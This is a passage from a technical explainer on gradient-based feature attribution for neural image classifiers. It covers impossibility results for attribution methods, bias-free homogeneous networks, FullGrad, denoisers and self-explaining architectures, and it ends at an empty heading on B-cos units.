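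Removing the pixels one at a time produces the same change of order, so the second pixel does contribute more to the score of the darker image. Srinivas and Fleuret call such rankings counter-intuitive because the score is more sensitive to the first pixel at both images. The rankings are odd only if one expects greater sensitivity to a pixel to mean a greater contribution from it.

Gradient times input adds up to 28 and 10.5, 4 too much each time, because it leaves out the constant of −4. Reporting that constant as one extra number would satisfy both requirements but would not show which pixels it relates to. Srinivas and Fleuret instead divide it among the network's bias terms. They also point out that the gradient does not depend on the bias term added to the final score. Randomising only that term would change the score but not the gradient map.

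The proof has exceptions. The constant cancels out of the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline if the model is linear or if both inputs lie in the same linear region. In a network without bias terms, the constant is zero everywhere.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give up weak dependence so that their attributions sum exactly to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this choice limits what the attributions can reveal about how the model behaves.

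They treat reading a map as a choice between two hypotheses about the model, such as "slightly brightening this pixel raises the score" and "slightly brightening it lowers the score". A reader's performance is the worst-case probability of being right when the first hypothesis is true, plus the worst-case probability of being right when the second is true. Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, and someone who always gives the same answer gets 1 + 0 = 1.

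The theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum exactly to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on a baseline, or its average output over reference images. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of models are the sum of the attributions for each, so that in an additive model each pixel gets the contribution of its own curve. If the class of possible models is rich enough, for some questions no way of reading such a method's maps can bring the total above 1.

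The proof uses models that are additive over the inputs, so interactions play no part in it. A single pixel with brightness 0.5 and a black baseline is enough to show the idea:

| Score | Score at 0.5 | Integrated gradient and Shapley value | Slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $2x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.25)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.25)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

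Slightly brightening the pixel raises the first score, has no effect on the second and lowers the third. The attribution is 0.5 in all three cases, so a reader who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart. More generally, the attribution fixes how much a curve rises between the baseline and the image, but the curve can still have any slope at the image.

This construction needs nonlinear models, because among linear models an attribution of 0.5 at brightness 0.5 leaves only one possible slope. Bilodeau and colleagues call the model classes they need "moderately rich" and say that neural networks easily qualify. They consider questions such as how the model behaves near the input, whether it relies on a feature it should ignore, and what a person could change to get a different decision.

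The theorem applies to integrated gradients and SHAP because they meet both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It establishes that some pairs of models with the same attribution behave in opposite ways, but not how often trained networks differ like that. The experiments suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, since on image data all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested did little better than guessing.

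The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. It separates the three models in the table, and in general it shows whether a sufficiently small change to a pixel raises the score, lowers it or has no effect. A change is small enough if it stays within the linear region around the image, and these regions are usually tiny in trained networks. The gradient can't show the effect of a larger change. For example, the scores $x$ and $x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.6)$ have the same value and slope at $x = 0.5$, but if the brightness $x$ rises to 0.8, the first score rises to 0.8 and the second falls to 0.2.

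Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model several times to answer it. They found that this can work better than many complicated attribution methods. For example, to find out whether making a patch of the image 10% brighter raises the score, one can brighten the patch and compute the score again.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related impossibility result and argues that it is bleaker than the one from Bilodeau and colleagues. According to the paper, their result assumes complex functions with many linear pieces, while attributions to single features already fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features. The wheel example is consistent with these findings.

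### Every method fits its own neighbourhood

A 2022 comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey report, found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different explanations of the same prediction. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model, but on different sets of altered inputs. In symbols, the explanation is

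$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi),$$

where $x_0$ is the image, $\xi$ a random alteration drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, $\mathcal{G}$ the class of simple functions, and $\ell$ a measure of the mismatch between $g$ and the model $f$. The table gives the choices that produce seven of the eight methods.

| Method | Images that the linear function has to fit | What it has to match |
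|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The image with added noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The image with added noise | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Copies of the image scaled towards zero, as the scaling shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Copies scaled by anything from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | The image with random groups of pixels set to zero | Scores |
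| Occlusion | The image with one pixel set to zero | Falls in score |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. It fits the scheme because a linear function has one slope per pixel, and the number closest to a set of varying slopes, in squared distance, is their average. The same reasoning gives integrated gradients when the slopes are taken with respect to the scaling, which is why that method multiplies by the pixel values. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit the scheme.

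Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Take the simple function whose largest error over all possible inputs is as small as possible, and call that error $d$:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x).$$

However well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. The proof takes the input at which the explanation is most wrong and uses the straight line from the image to that input as the new neighbourhood. The error at the end of the line is the explanation's largest error anywhere, which is at least $d$ because even the best simple function has a largest error of $d$.

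The saturating one-pixel network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is an example, with brightness $x$ from 0 to 2 and error measured as the absolute difference. The best straight line, $0.25 + 0.5x$, is off by 0.25 at brightness 0, 1 and 2, so $d$ is 0.25. The gradient at $x = 2$ gives the flat line at height 1, which matches the network between 1 and 2 but is off by 1 at brightness 0.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the model or the type of data, but it is weaker than its name suggests, because the new neighbourhood may lead to an input that nobody would ever give the classifier. If the model belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, $d$ is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

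The accompanying experiment is closer to practice, although it used tabular data instead of images. Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. A small change counted as good. When they set those features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion did best. When they added noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. A test that uses one kind of alteration, such as the deletion curves, therefore favours the methods built on that kind.

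Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods that recover the model when it is simple. For continuous data and a linear model, the gradient meets this criterion because it returns the weights, while integrated gradients fail it because they return the weights times the input. Han and colleagues note that a small change to the loss would remove the multiplication. But the criterion favours readers who want slopes, and the weights times the input are the right answer for someone who wants contributions.

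### Different gradients behind the same predictions

So far the class score itself has counted as the thing to explain. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021), Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that a classifier's probabilities don't determine its class scores. If one adds the same function $g$ of the image to the score of every class, it cancels in the softmax:

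$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = P_c(x).$$

No probability changes, and neither does any decision, but every class's gradient map changes by the gradient of $g$.

Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and two classes have scores $S_A = 2a$ and $S_B = b$. At (1, 1) the scores are 2 and 1, and class A has a probability of 73%. Adding $g = -2a + 5b$ to both scores gives $S_A = 5b$ and $S_B = -2a + 6b$. The scores at (1, 1) are now 5 and 4, but the class probabilities are unchanged, both there and at every other image. The gradient map for A, however, has changed from (2, 0) to (0, 5), so the important pixel is now $b$ instead of $a$. If $g(x) = \lambda \sum_i p_i x_i$, where the $p_i$ form any picture and $\lambda$ is large, every class's gradient map looks like that picture.

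Han and colleagues cite this result when they list Grad-CAM and other methods based on class-score gradients among those whose maps do not depend on the model. That claim is too strong, since Grad-CAM's maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Each gradient map in the example is also exact for small changes in its own score. The difficulty is that a class score can contain a part that never affects a decision, and the score's gradient map includes that part.

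There is a simple reply, which is to explain a quantity in which $g$ cancels. In the example, $S_A - S_B$ is $2a - b$ in both versions, with the gradient (2, −1). For a classifier with many classes, one can use the logarithm of the probability:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of $g$ is added once and subtracted once, and cancels. The map fades as $P_c$ approaches 1. Dividing it by $1 - P_c$ prevents this and gives the gradient of the log-odds, which is the gradient of the class's own score minus a weighted average of the other classes' score gradients.

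The reply works only if the two networks give the same probabilities at every possible input, not just the inputs anyone will give them. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues that two models can make the same predictions at infinitely many points and still have very different gradients. He traces many reported failures of gradient explanations to this.

Digital images provide a drastic example. In an ordinary digital image, a pixel's brightness is one of 256 levels, 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1. Add the term

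$$0.01 \sin(510\pi x_i)$$

to a single class score. It is zero at each of the 256 levels, so the new model gives every digital image exactly the same scores and probabilities as before. But its slope at each level is 0.01 × 510π, or about 16, so the derivative with respect to pixel $i$ is now 16 higher at every digital image. The difference between two class scores changes in the same way, because only one of them contains the term. A different factor for each pixel would produce any gradient map at all.

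A reader of Srinivas's essay asked whether integrated gradients have the same problem. They are immune to this particular term, because it is zero at both the image and the baseline and involves only one pixel. They are not immune to

$$\sin^2(255\pi a)\, b,$$

which is also zero for every digital image. With a black baseline, it moves $b/2$ of the attribution from pixel $a$ to pixel $b$ whenever $a$ isn't black, because the squared sine averages ½ along the path. Shapley values with a black baseline don't change, since they use only the scores of digital images. They do rely on partly blacked-out images, though, and a network could treat those quite differently without changing its output for any photograph. Another reader raised this point in the comments, writing that the real problem is models that "agree nearly everywhere of interest".

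Although nobody expects training to produce a sine wave with 255 cycles between black and white, ruling it out requires an assumption about the model. Srinivas proposes to enforce one by making the model as smooth as possible. Suppose that a pixel's derivative changes by at most $L$ per unit of brightness. The scores at two neighbouring brightness levels then determine the derivative to within $L/510$, so two such models that agree on all digital images have derivatives that differ by at most $L/255$. A smaller $L$ means that the model's scores on digital images determine its gradient map more precisely.

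Srinivas sees the same arbitrariness in a network's internal features, because a change that makes them unrecognizable can be undone in the next layer, leaving every output the same. So attributing to internal units instead of pixels doesn't avoid the problem.

### Restricting the model, or explaining it afterwards

All of these results have exceptions, such as networks without bias terms, models too simple to bend between the baseline and the image, models in the same class as the explanation, and smooth models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly finds, using learning theory, that an explanation of a single prediction provides no tangible information about the decision function unless one also knows that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

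A gradient map, together with the image's score and its distance to the nearest border of its linear region, determines the score at every image within that distance. For ordinary networks this is nearly useless because the distances are so small. One can instead restrict the network before or during training so that a short explanation describes it exactly, or at least over a useful range.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to do this. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute as a conflict between two schools. The intrinsic school holds that people can explain only models designed to be explained. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view in 2019, arguing that unexplained models are too risky for important decisions and that models designed to be explained need not be less accurate. The post-hoc school holds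 that people can also explain a finished model of any kind, even if that is difficult, and that methods that work for every model are more useful.

The impossibility results support Rudin's side on one point, by showing that a better formula for the map cannot provide everything people want from it when the network is unrestricted. But they only cover explanations that give one number per input. They don't rule out other post-hoc explanations, such as running the model on altered images to answer a specific question.

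Madsen and colleagues raise practical objections to the intrinsic school. Most companies use ready-made models and lack the expertise to build explainable ones. The simple designs they could build, such as decision trees, perform worse. Madsen and colleagues see few successes for the post-hoc school either and recommend looking for approaches outside both. They discuss models designed to make an explanation's faithfulness easy to measure, models trained to make their explanations faithful, and models that output an explanation along with the prediction.

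Their most important objection for image classifiers is that designers often restrict only part of a model. In older language models with attention, the output is a weighted sum, and the weights show exactly how much each item counts. But a recurrent network computes those items and can mix information from all the words into each one, so the weights may not measure the importance of individual words, though people read them that way. A convolutional network that ends by adding up one score for each position in the image has the same weakness. The sum is exact, but each score may depend on pixels anywhere in the image.

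## Networks without bias terms

In a ReLU network, gradient times input, summed over the pixels, differs from the class score by a constant that is fixed within the image's linear region and comes from the network's bias terms. Building and training the network without bias terms removes this constant, so the sum equals the class score exactly.

### Why the pixel values add up

Take a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling with no bias terms, and multiply the image by a positive number $k$. Every weighted sum in the first layer becomes $k$ times as large, because no constant is added to it. A ReLU preserves the factor, since multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign: $\mathrm{ReLU}(kz) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. In a pooling block, the largest value remains the largest. The first layer's outputs are therefore $k$ times as large as before, and the same argument applies to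 every later layer, so

$$f(kx) = k f(x) \quad \text{for all } k > 0.$$

A function with this property is called homogeneous.

No unit switches on or off during this scaling, so all brighter and darker copies of an image lie in the same linear region. If the network computes $w^\top x + c$ there, then $f(kx)$ is $k w^\top x + c$ and $k f(x)$ is $k w^\top x + kc$. These are equal for every $k$ only if $c$ is zero. Since $w$ is the gradient,

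$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

and gradient times input adds up to the class score.

The gradient times the input also equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which is a black image if zero encodes black. The path from zero to the image consists of scaled-down copies of the image, so the gradient is $w$ all along it, and the average gradient is also $w$. In a network with biases, the same path can cross many linear regions, so the gradient can change along it.

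Removing the biases can make the gradient less reliable for small changes. If a patch of the image is zero, every first-layer unit over it has an input of zero, so the image lies on the border of a linear region. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ at $a = 0$, software usually sets the derivative to 0, but increasing $a$ to 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. On digits with a black background, the map can therefore omit the effect of brightening a background pixel. The attributions still sum to the score because a unit with zero input contributes nothing to it.

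### Which layers keep the property

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) identified which common layers are homogeneous. These include the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Average pooling, min-pooling and skip connections, which add a layer's input to a later output, are also homogeneous. The softmax is not, but this does not matter when the score to be explained comes before it.

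Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The subtraction and the addition both act as biases. Hesse and colleagues avoided these biases by using a version of ResNet-50 that trains without normalisation.

Another solution is to keep only the division and the learned factor. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) does this in a network that removes noise from photographs. The network becomes homogeneous only after training, when it divides by a stored standard deviation that does not depend on the current images. Layer normalisation is unsuitable because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current image, so doubling the pixel values leaves the layer's output unchanged. Markou measured the relative difference between $f(kx)$ and $k f(x)$. It stayed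 below 0.0001 for the finished network, but a single layer normalisation raised it to about 0.9.

Hesse and colleagues also prove the more general result that if $f(kx) = k^p f(x)$ for some $p \geq 1$, integrated gradients from zero equal gradient times input divided by $p$. The earlier example $x_1^2 x_2$ has $p = 3$. At (3, 1), its gradient times input is (18, 9). Dividing by 3 gives (6, 3), the integrated gradients found before.

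In a bias-free network, gradient times input therefore has all the properties that Sundararajan and colleagues proved for integrated gradients. In general, it lacks two of them: exactness in sum, and the guarantee that if the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a nonzero value. It violates both for the saturating network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, but no bias-free network can compute this function, since a bias-free score cannot level off as the whole image gets brighter.

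### Accuracy, speed and test scores

Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases. The table shows how often the correct class was among the top five, and the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between maps with biases | Difference without |
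|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral. Hesse and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal, which is fair for VGG16, but ResNet-50's error rate rises by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) reports that the standard ResNet-50's first guess was correct 76.12% of the time, compared with 75.81% without batch normalisation and 73.51% without batch normalisation or biases. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the biases.

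*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that for inputs with large enough values, the gradient of a random network is very likely to be close to that of the same network with its biases set to zero. But the large differences in the table suggest that trained networks are far from this limit on ordinary photographs.

The map takes one gradient calculation, whereas integrated gradients needed about 128 to converge in these experiments. This matters most when the map is used in training. An attribution prior is an extra term in the training objective that penalises unwanted maps, such as those that assign importance to a feature the model should ignore. Hesse and colleagues compared their bias-free method with Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines drawn from the data. On medical survey data, Expected Gradients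 needed about 32 baselines to match the bias-free method and did slightly better with more. With 32 baselines, one training step of ResNet-50 took 1.12 seconds, about 130 times as long as the 0.0086 seconds for the bias-free method.

They also tested how well the maps rank pixels. For the first two measures, they kept only the pixels with positive values, or only those with negative values, and gradually masked them, starting with the values closest to zero. The measures are the areas under the curve of the class score. The last two are areas under the curve of accuracy as they kept or removed the pixels with the largest absolute values. Blurred pixels replaced the masked ones. These are the results for the bias-free AlexNet:

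| Method | Gradient calculations | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower is better) | Keep largest (higher is better) | Remove largest (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
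| Random ranking | – | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

The first two rows agree because, by the theorem, both methods produce the same map. The plain gradient barely beats chance on the first measure and does worse than chance on the second, but it scores best on the last. Hesse and colleagues do not report gradient times input for the ordinary AlexNet, so we can't tell whether removing the biases improved its rankings.

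The bias-free AlexNet also kept the same accuracy when the contrast of the test images was lowered, while the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply. Without bias terms, lowering the contrast multiplies all the class scores by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest. The probabilities do change. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, and halving the contrast reduces the scores to 1 and 0.5 and that probability to 62%.

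### Exact in sum but not for removal

A bias-free network can still have interactions. The functions $\max(a, b)$ and $\min(a, b)$ are simple examples. Max-pooling computes the first, and the second equals $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. They resemble OR and AND. This is how they behave at (3, 2) with a baseline of zero:

| | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
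| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Shapley values | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Fall in score if $a$ is removed | 1 | 2 |
| Fall in score if $b$ is removed | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in score if both are removed | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a network has two inputs, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$. If the score is their maximum, gradient times input attributes the whole score of 3 to $a$, but removing $a$ lowers the score by only 1, because the maximum is then $b$. If the score is their minimum, gradient times input attributes nothing to $a$, although removing $a$ lowers the score from 2 to zero. In both cases, the attributions sum to the score and give the exact effect of small changes to the inputs.

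The maps can also change abruptly. If $b$ rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the map for the maximum goes from (3, 0) to (0, 3.01), although the score rises by only 0.01. The Shapley values stay close to (1.5, 1.5).

As in a linear model, gradient times input gives no credit to pixels with a value of zero. Consider a unit that detects a bright pixel next to a dark one, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. At (1, 0), its output is 1 and its map is (1, 0). The output depends on $b$ being dark, since it would be 0 if $b$ were white, but the map gives $b$ no credit. Similarly, if a bias-free network recognises a black digit on white paper, the map gives all the credit to the paper. Removal with a black baseline has the same limitation, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing.

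For most ImageNet classifiers, the software first subtracts an average colour from the images. Black pixels then have negative values and can receive credit, while pixels of the average colour always receive none. A bias-free network gives an all-zero image a score of 0 for every class, and therefore equal probabilities, whatever colour zero represents.

### Changing which colour counts as zero

The choice of zero can change the map even when it makes no difference to the predictions. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this with two networks for MNIST digits. The first, with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, takes brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black is −1 and white is 0. It has the same weights, but different biases in its first layer. If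 a list of numbers $m$ is added to the image, a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ needs the new bias

$$b' = b - w^\top m,$$

so that $w^\top(x + m) + b' = w^\top x + b$. All later values are then the same. Both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly, with identical scores and gradients for corresponding images.

Gradient times input differs between the two networks. For example, if 1 is subtracted from the pixel in the one-pixel network $f(x) = x$, the equivalent network is $f(x) = x + 1$. The derivative is 1 in both, so gradient times input equals the pixel's value in each network's input. For a white pixel, this is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. For a black pixel, it is 0 and −1.

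Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also change, because zero now represents white instead of black. With a black baseline, they stay the same. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant brightness, the maps changed for every baseline they tried. They could also choose a pattern that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that such methods are unreliable. A narrower reading is that the baseline has to change along with the images. If a checkerboard is added to every image, adding it to the old baseline too restores the original integrated gradients, because the path then passes through the same scores. The experiment therefore shows that readers need to know the baseline to interpret a map of contributions.

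Whether a network is bias-free depends on how the images are encoded. The network $f(x) = x$ has no bias, but the equivalent network for images whose pixel values are shifted by a constant does. Removing the biases from a network therefore does not determine which baseline is right.

### Assigning part of the score to the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret keep the biases and give them a share of the score. Each bias can be treated as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. With these inputs included, the network has no biases left, so the result for bias-free networks applies:

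$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

The first sum is gradient times input. The second adds up, for each bias $b_j$, the bias times the derivative of the score with respect to it. Srinivas and Fleuret call the gradient map together with these products the full-gradients. Their impossibility result for maps does not apply to the decomposition, because the decomposition contains more numbers than the image has pixels.

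For the earlier example row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and the bias of the only active unit contributes −0.5. These add up to the score of 0.5.

Attributions that sum to the correct score can still be hard to interpret. The saturating network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has two biases, both equal to 1. At $x = 2$, the pixel and the inner bias get 0, and the outer bias gets the whole score of 1. At $x = 0$, the pixel and the outer bias get the same values, but the inner bias gets −1. Increasing the pixel from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1 by switching off the inner unit, but a reader can see this only by comparing the two decompositions.

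The biases also include constants that are not bias parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret report that the stored averages in batch normalisation are often much larger than the ordinary biases. A curved activation function $\sigma$ contributes another constant, because its tangent at $z$ generally does not pass through the origin. This constant is the tangent's intercept, $\sigma(z) - z\,\sigma'(z)$, which is zero for a ReLU.

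A convolutional layer applies the same filter and bias at every position, so its bias parts form a small picture for each filter. FullGrad resizes these pictures to the size of the image and adds them to gradient times input:

$$S(x) = \psi\!\left(\nabla f(x) \odot x\right) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \psi\!\left(B_{l,c}(x)\right).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $B_{l,c}$ is the map of bias parts for filter $c$ in layer $l$. The function $\psi$ is the processing before display, which usually takes absolute values, rescales them and resizes the map.

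This processing makes the displayed map approximate, because it discards signs and changes the relative sizes of the parts. In the row example, taking absolute values alone turns 1 and −0.5 into 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5 instead of 0.5. FullGrad also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, since they have no position in the image. Without the processing, the map's values and these missing biases would add up to the score. But a bias part at one position belongs to a unit that responds to a whole patch, not to a single pixel.

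Srinivas and Fleuret compared FullGrad with Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and versions of SmoothGrad. For a VGG-16 classifier on ImageNet, they blacked out the lowest-ranked pixels and measured how much the top class's output changed. FullGrad caused the smallest change. They chose the lowest-ranked pixels because, when the highest-ranked were removed first, several methods had done about as well as random removal. In the remove-and-retrain test ROAR, using a nine-layer network on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, removing FullGrad's highest-ranked pixels lowered accuracy the most. These results support FullGrad's ranking of pixels, but neither test measures whether the values it assigns to them are exact.

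### Denoising networks as adaptive filters

Newer bias-free image classifiers are hard to find, but researchers have continued to develop bias-free networks for denoising, in which the output is a cleaned-up version of a noisy image. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU denoiser's output for a noisy image $y$ is $A_y y + b_y$. The matrix $A_y$ contains the derivative of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel, and both $A_y$ and $b_y$ depend on the image. Without biases, $b_y$ is zero and

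$$f(y) = A_y y.$$

Each row of $A_y$ is the gradient map of one output pixel. It can be read as a filter, the weights with which the network averages the noisy pixels to produce that output pixel. In flat areas the filters average over a wide neighbourhood, while near an edge they mostly use pixels on the same side as the output pixel. The filters widen as the noise increases.

Removing the biases also helps at noise levels above those in training. Networks with biases performed poorly at these levels, where $b_y$ grew rapidly, but the bias-free versions worked well even at more than ten times the training noise. Homogeneity suits denoising because a photograph with rescaled pixel values is still a photograph. *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance* (2025) reports that a simple homogeneous denoiser beats more elaborate ones on unfamiliar types of noise.

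A denoiser with neither biases nor batch normalisation performs nearly as well as a standard one when each is tested at the noise level it was trained on. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) makes this comparison on a standard set of 12 images. At low noise, the standard network reached 34.92 decibels and the bias-free one 34.41, where higher is better. At high noise, they reached 27.17 and 27.19.

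Mohan and colleagues also examined the whole matrix using its singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix's effect into pairs of input and output patterns. The network measures how strongly each input pattern is present, multiplies that amount by a fixed strength, and adds that much of the corresponding output pattern. For ten photographs, most strengths were close to zero. When a strength was larger, its input and output patterns were nearly the same and resembled features of the clean image. The network therefore roughly keeps a small set of patterns and discards the rest.

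This description may not hold for every bias-free denoiser. A matrix with matching input and output patterns is symmetric, but Markou found that the newer network's matrix was strongly asymmetric, scoring 0.93 on a measure that is 0 for a symmetric matrix.

Mohan and colleagues caution that their interpretations are "very local", because small changes to the image can change the matrix. The filters show exactly how the noisy pixels add up to an output pixel in the given image, but the network might use different filters if one of those noisy pixels were set to black.

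Saied and Fleuret show that exactness in sum does not even require removing the biases. They put an arbitrary network $g$ inside a wrapper that subtracts the image's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $s$, applies $g$, and then reverses the first two steps:

$$f(y) = s\, g\!\left(\frac{y - \mu}{s}\right) + \mu.$$

Doubling the brightness of the noisy image doubles its mean and standard deviation, so the input to $g$ stays the same and the output doubles. The wrapped network is therefore homogeneous even if $g$ has biases, layer normalisation and curved activation functions. Its output equals its derivative matrix times its input wherever it is differentiable, and the weights in each filter add up to exactly 1. The wrapper added no measurable running time on a graphics processor.

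A similar wrapper works for classifiers. If $g$ is any differentiable class score and $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the image as a list of numbers, then

$$f(x) = \lVert x \rVert \, g\!\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}\right)$$

is homogeneous, and gradient times input adds up to $f(x)$. Among images of the same length, the wrapped score can depend on the pixels in as complicated a way as $g$ does. Exactness in sum therefore places almost no limit on how the network combines pixels.

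## Networks that apply an image-dependent linear map

In a ReLU network without bias terms, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights depend on the image only through which units are on. Some researchers have designed networks that choose these weights in other ways, so that people can read them as an explanation. The score has the form

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x,$$

where the network computes $W(x)$ from the image during the forward pass. With several classes, $W(x)$ is a matrix with one row per class. Multiplying a class's row by the image, value by value, gives contributions that add up to that class's score, so these explanations are exact in sum by construction.

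### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model and let its coefficients vary with the input:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

A neural network computes the coefficients $\theta_i$. The $h_i$ can be the pixels or a small number of learned features, such as types of pen stroke in a digit.

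They concede that without further constraints this model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network. They therefore add a penalty during training, which for pixels is

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \theta(x) \rVert.$$

If the penalty is zero, the coefficients equal the gradient, so they are exact for small changes as well as in sum. On MNIST, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the model reached 78.56%.

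Their test of faithfulness is less convincing. To remove a feature, they set its coefficient to zero and leave the other coefficients alone, so the score falls by exactly $\theta_i h_i$ whatever the coefficients are. For example, $f = x_1x_2$ can be written with the coefficients $(x_2, 0)$. The second coefficient is already zero, so removing the second feature this way changes nothing. But setting $x_2$ itself to zero makes the score zero, because the first coefficient is $x_2$.

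### Dynamic alignment units

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, build the whole network from units that compute their own weights. A unit with input $x$ outputs

$$w(x)^\top x, \qquad w(x) = g(Mx + b),$$

where $M$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ rescales the weights so that their length is at most 1. The constant $b$ affects only the weights, so it leaves no part of the output unexplained. The output equals the length of $w(x)$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them, and so cannot exceed $\lVert x \rVert$. To get near this maximum, the weights have to point in the same direction as the input.

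An unrestricted $M$ could achieve this trivially. If $M$ were the identity matrix and $b = 0$, the weights would always be a rescaled copy of the input, and the unit would not distinguish one image from another. Böhle and colleagues therefore limit the rank of $M$, the number of independent patterns it can produce. When they trained a unit of rank 3 to maximise its output on 3,072 noisy copies of three MNIST digits, $M$ stored the three digits without the noise. They report that networks of such units matched ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

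### The B-cos unit

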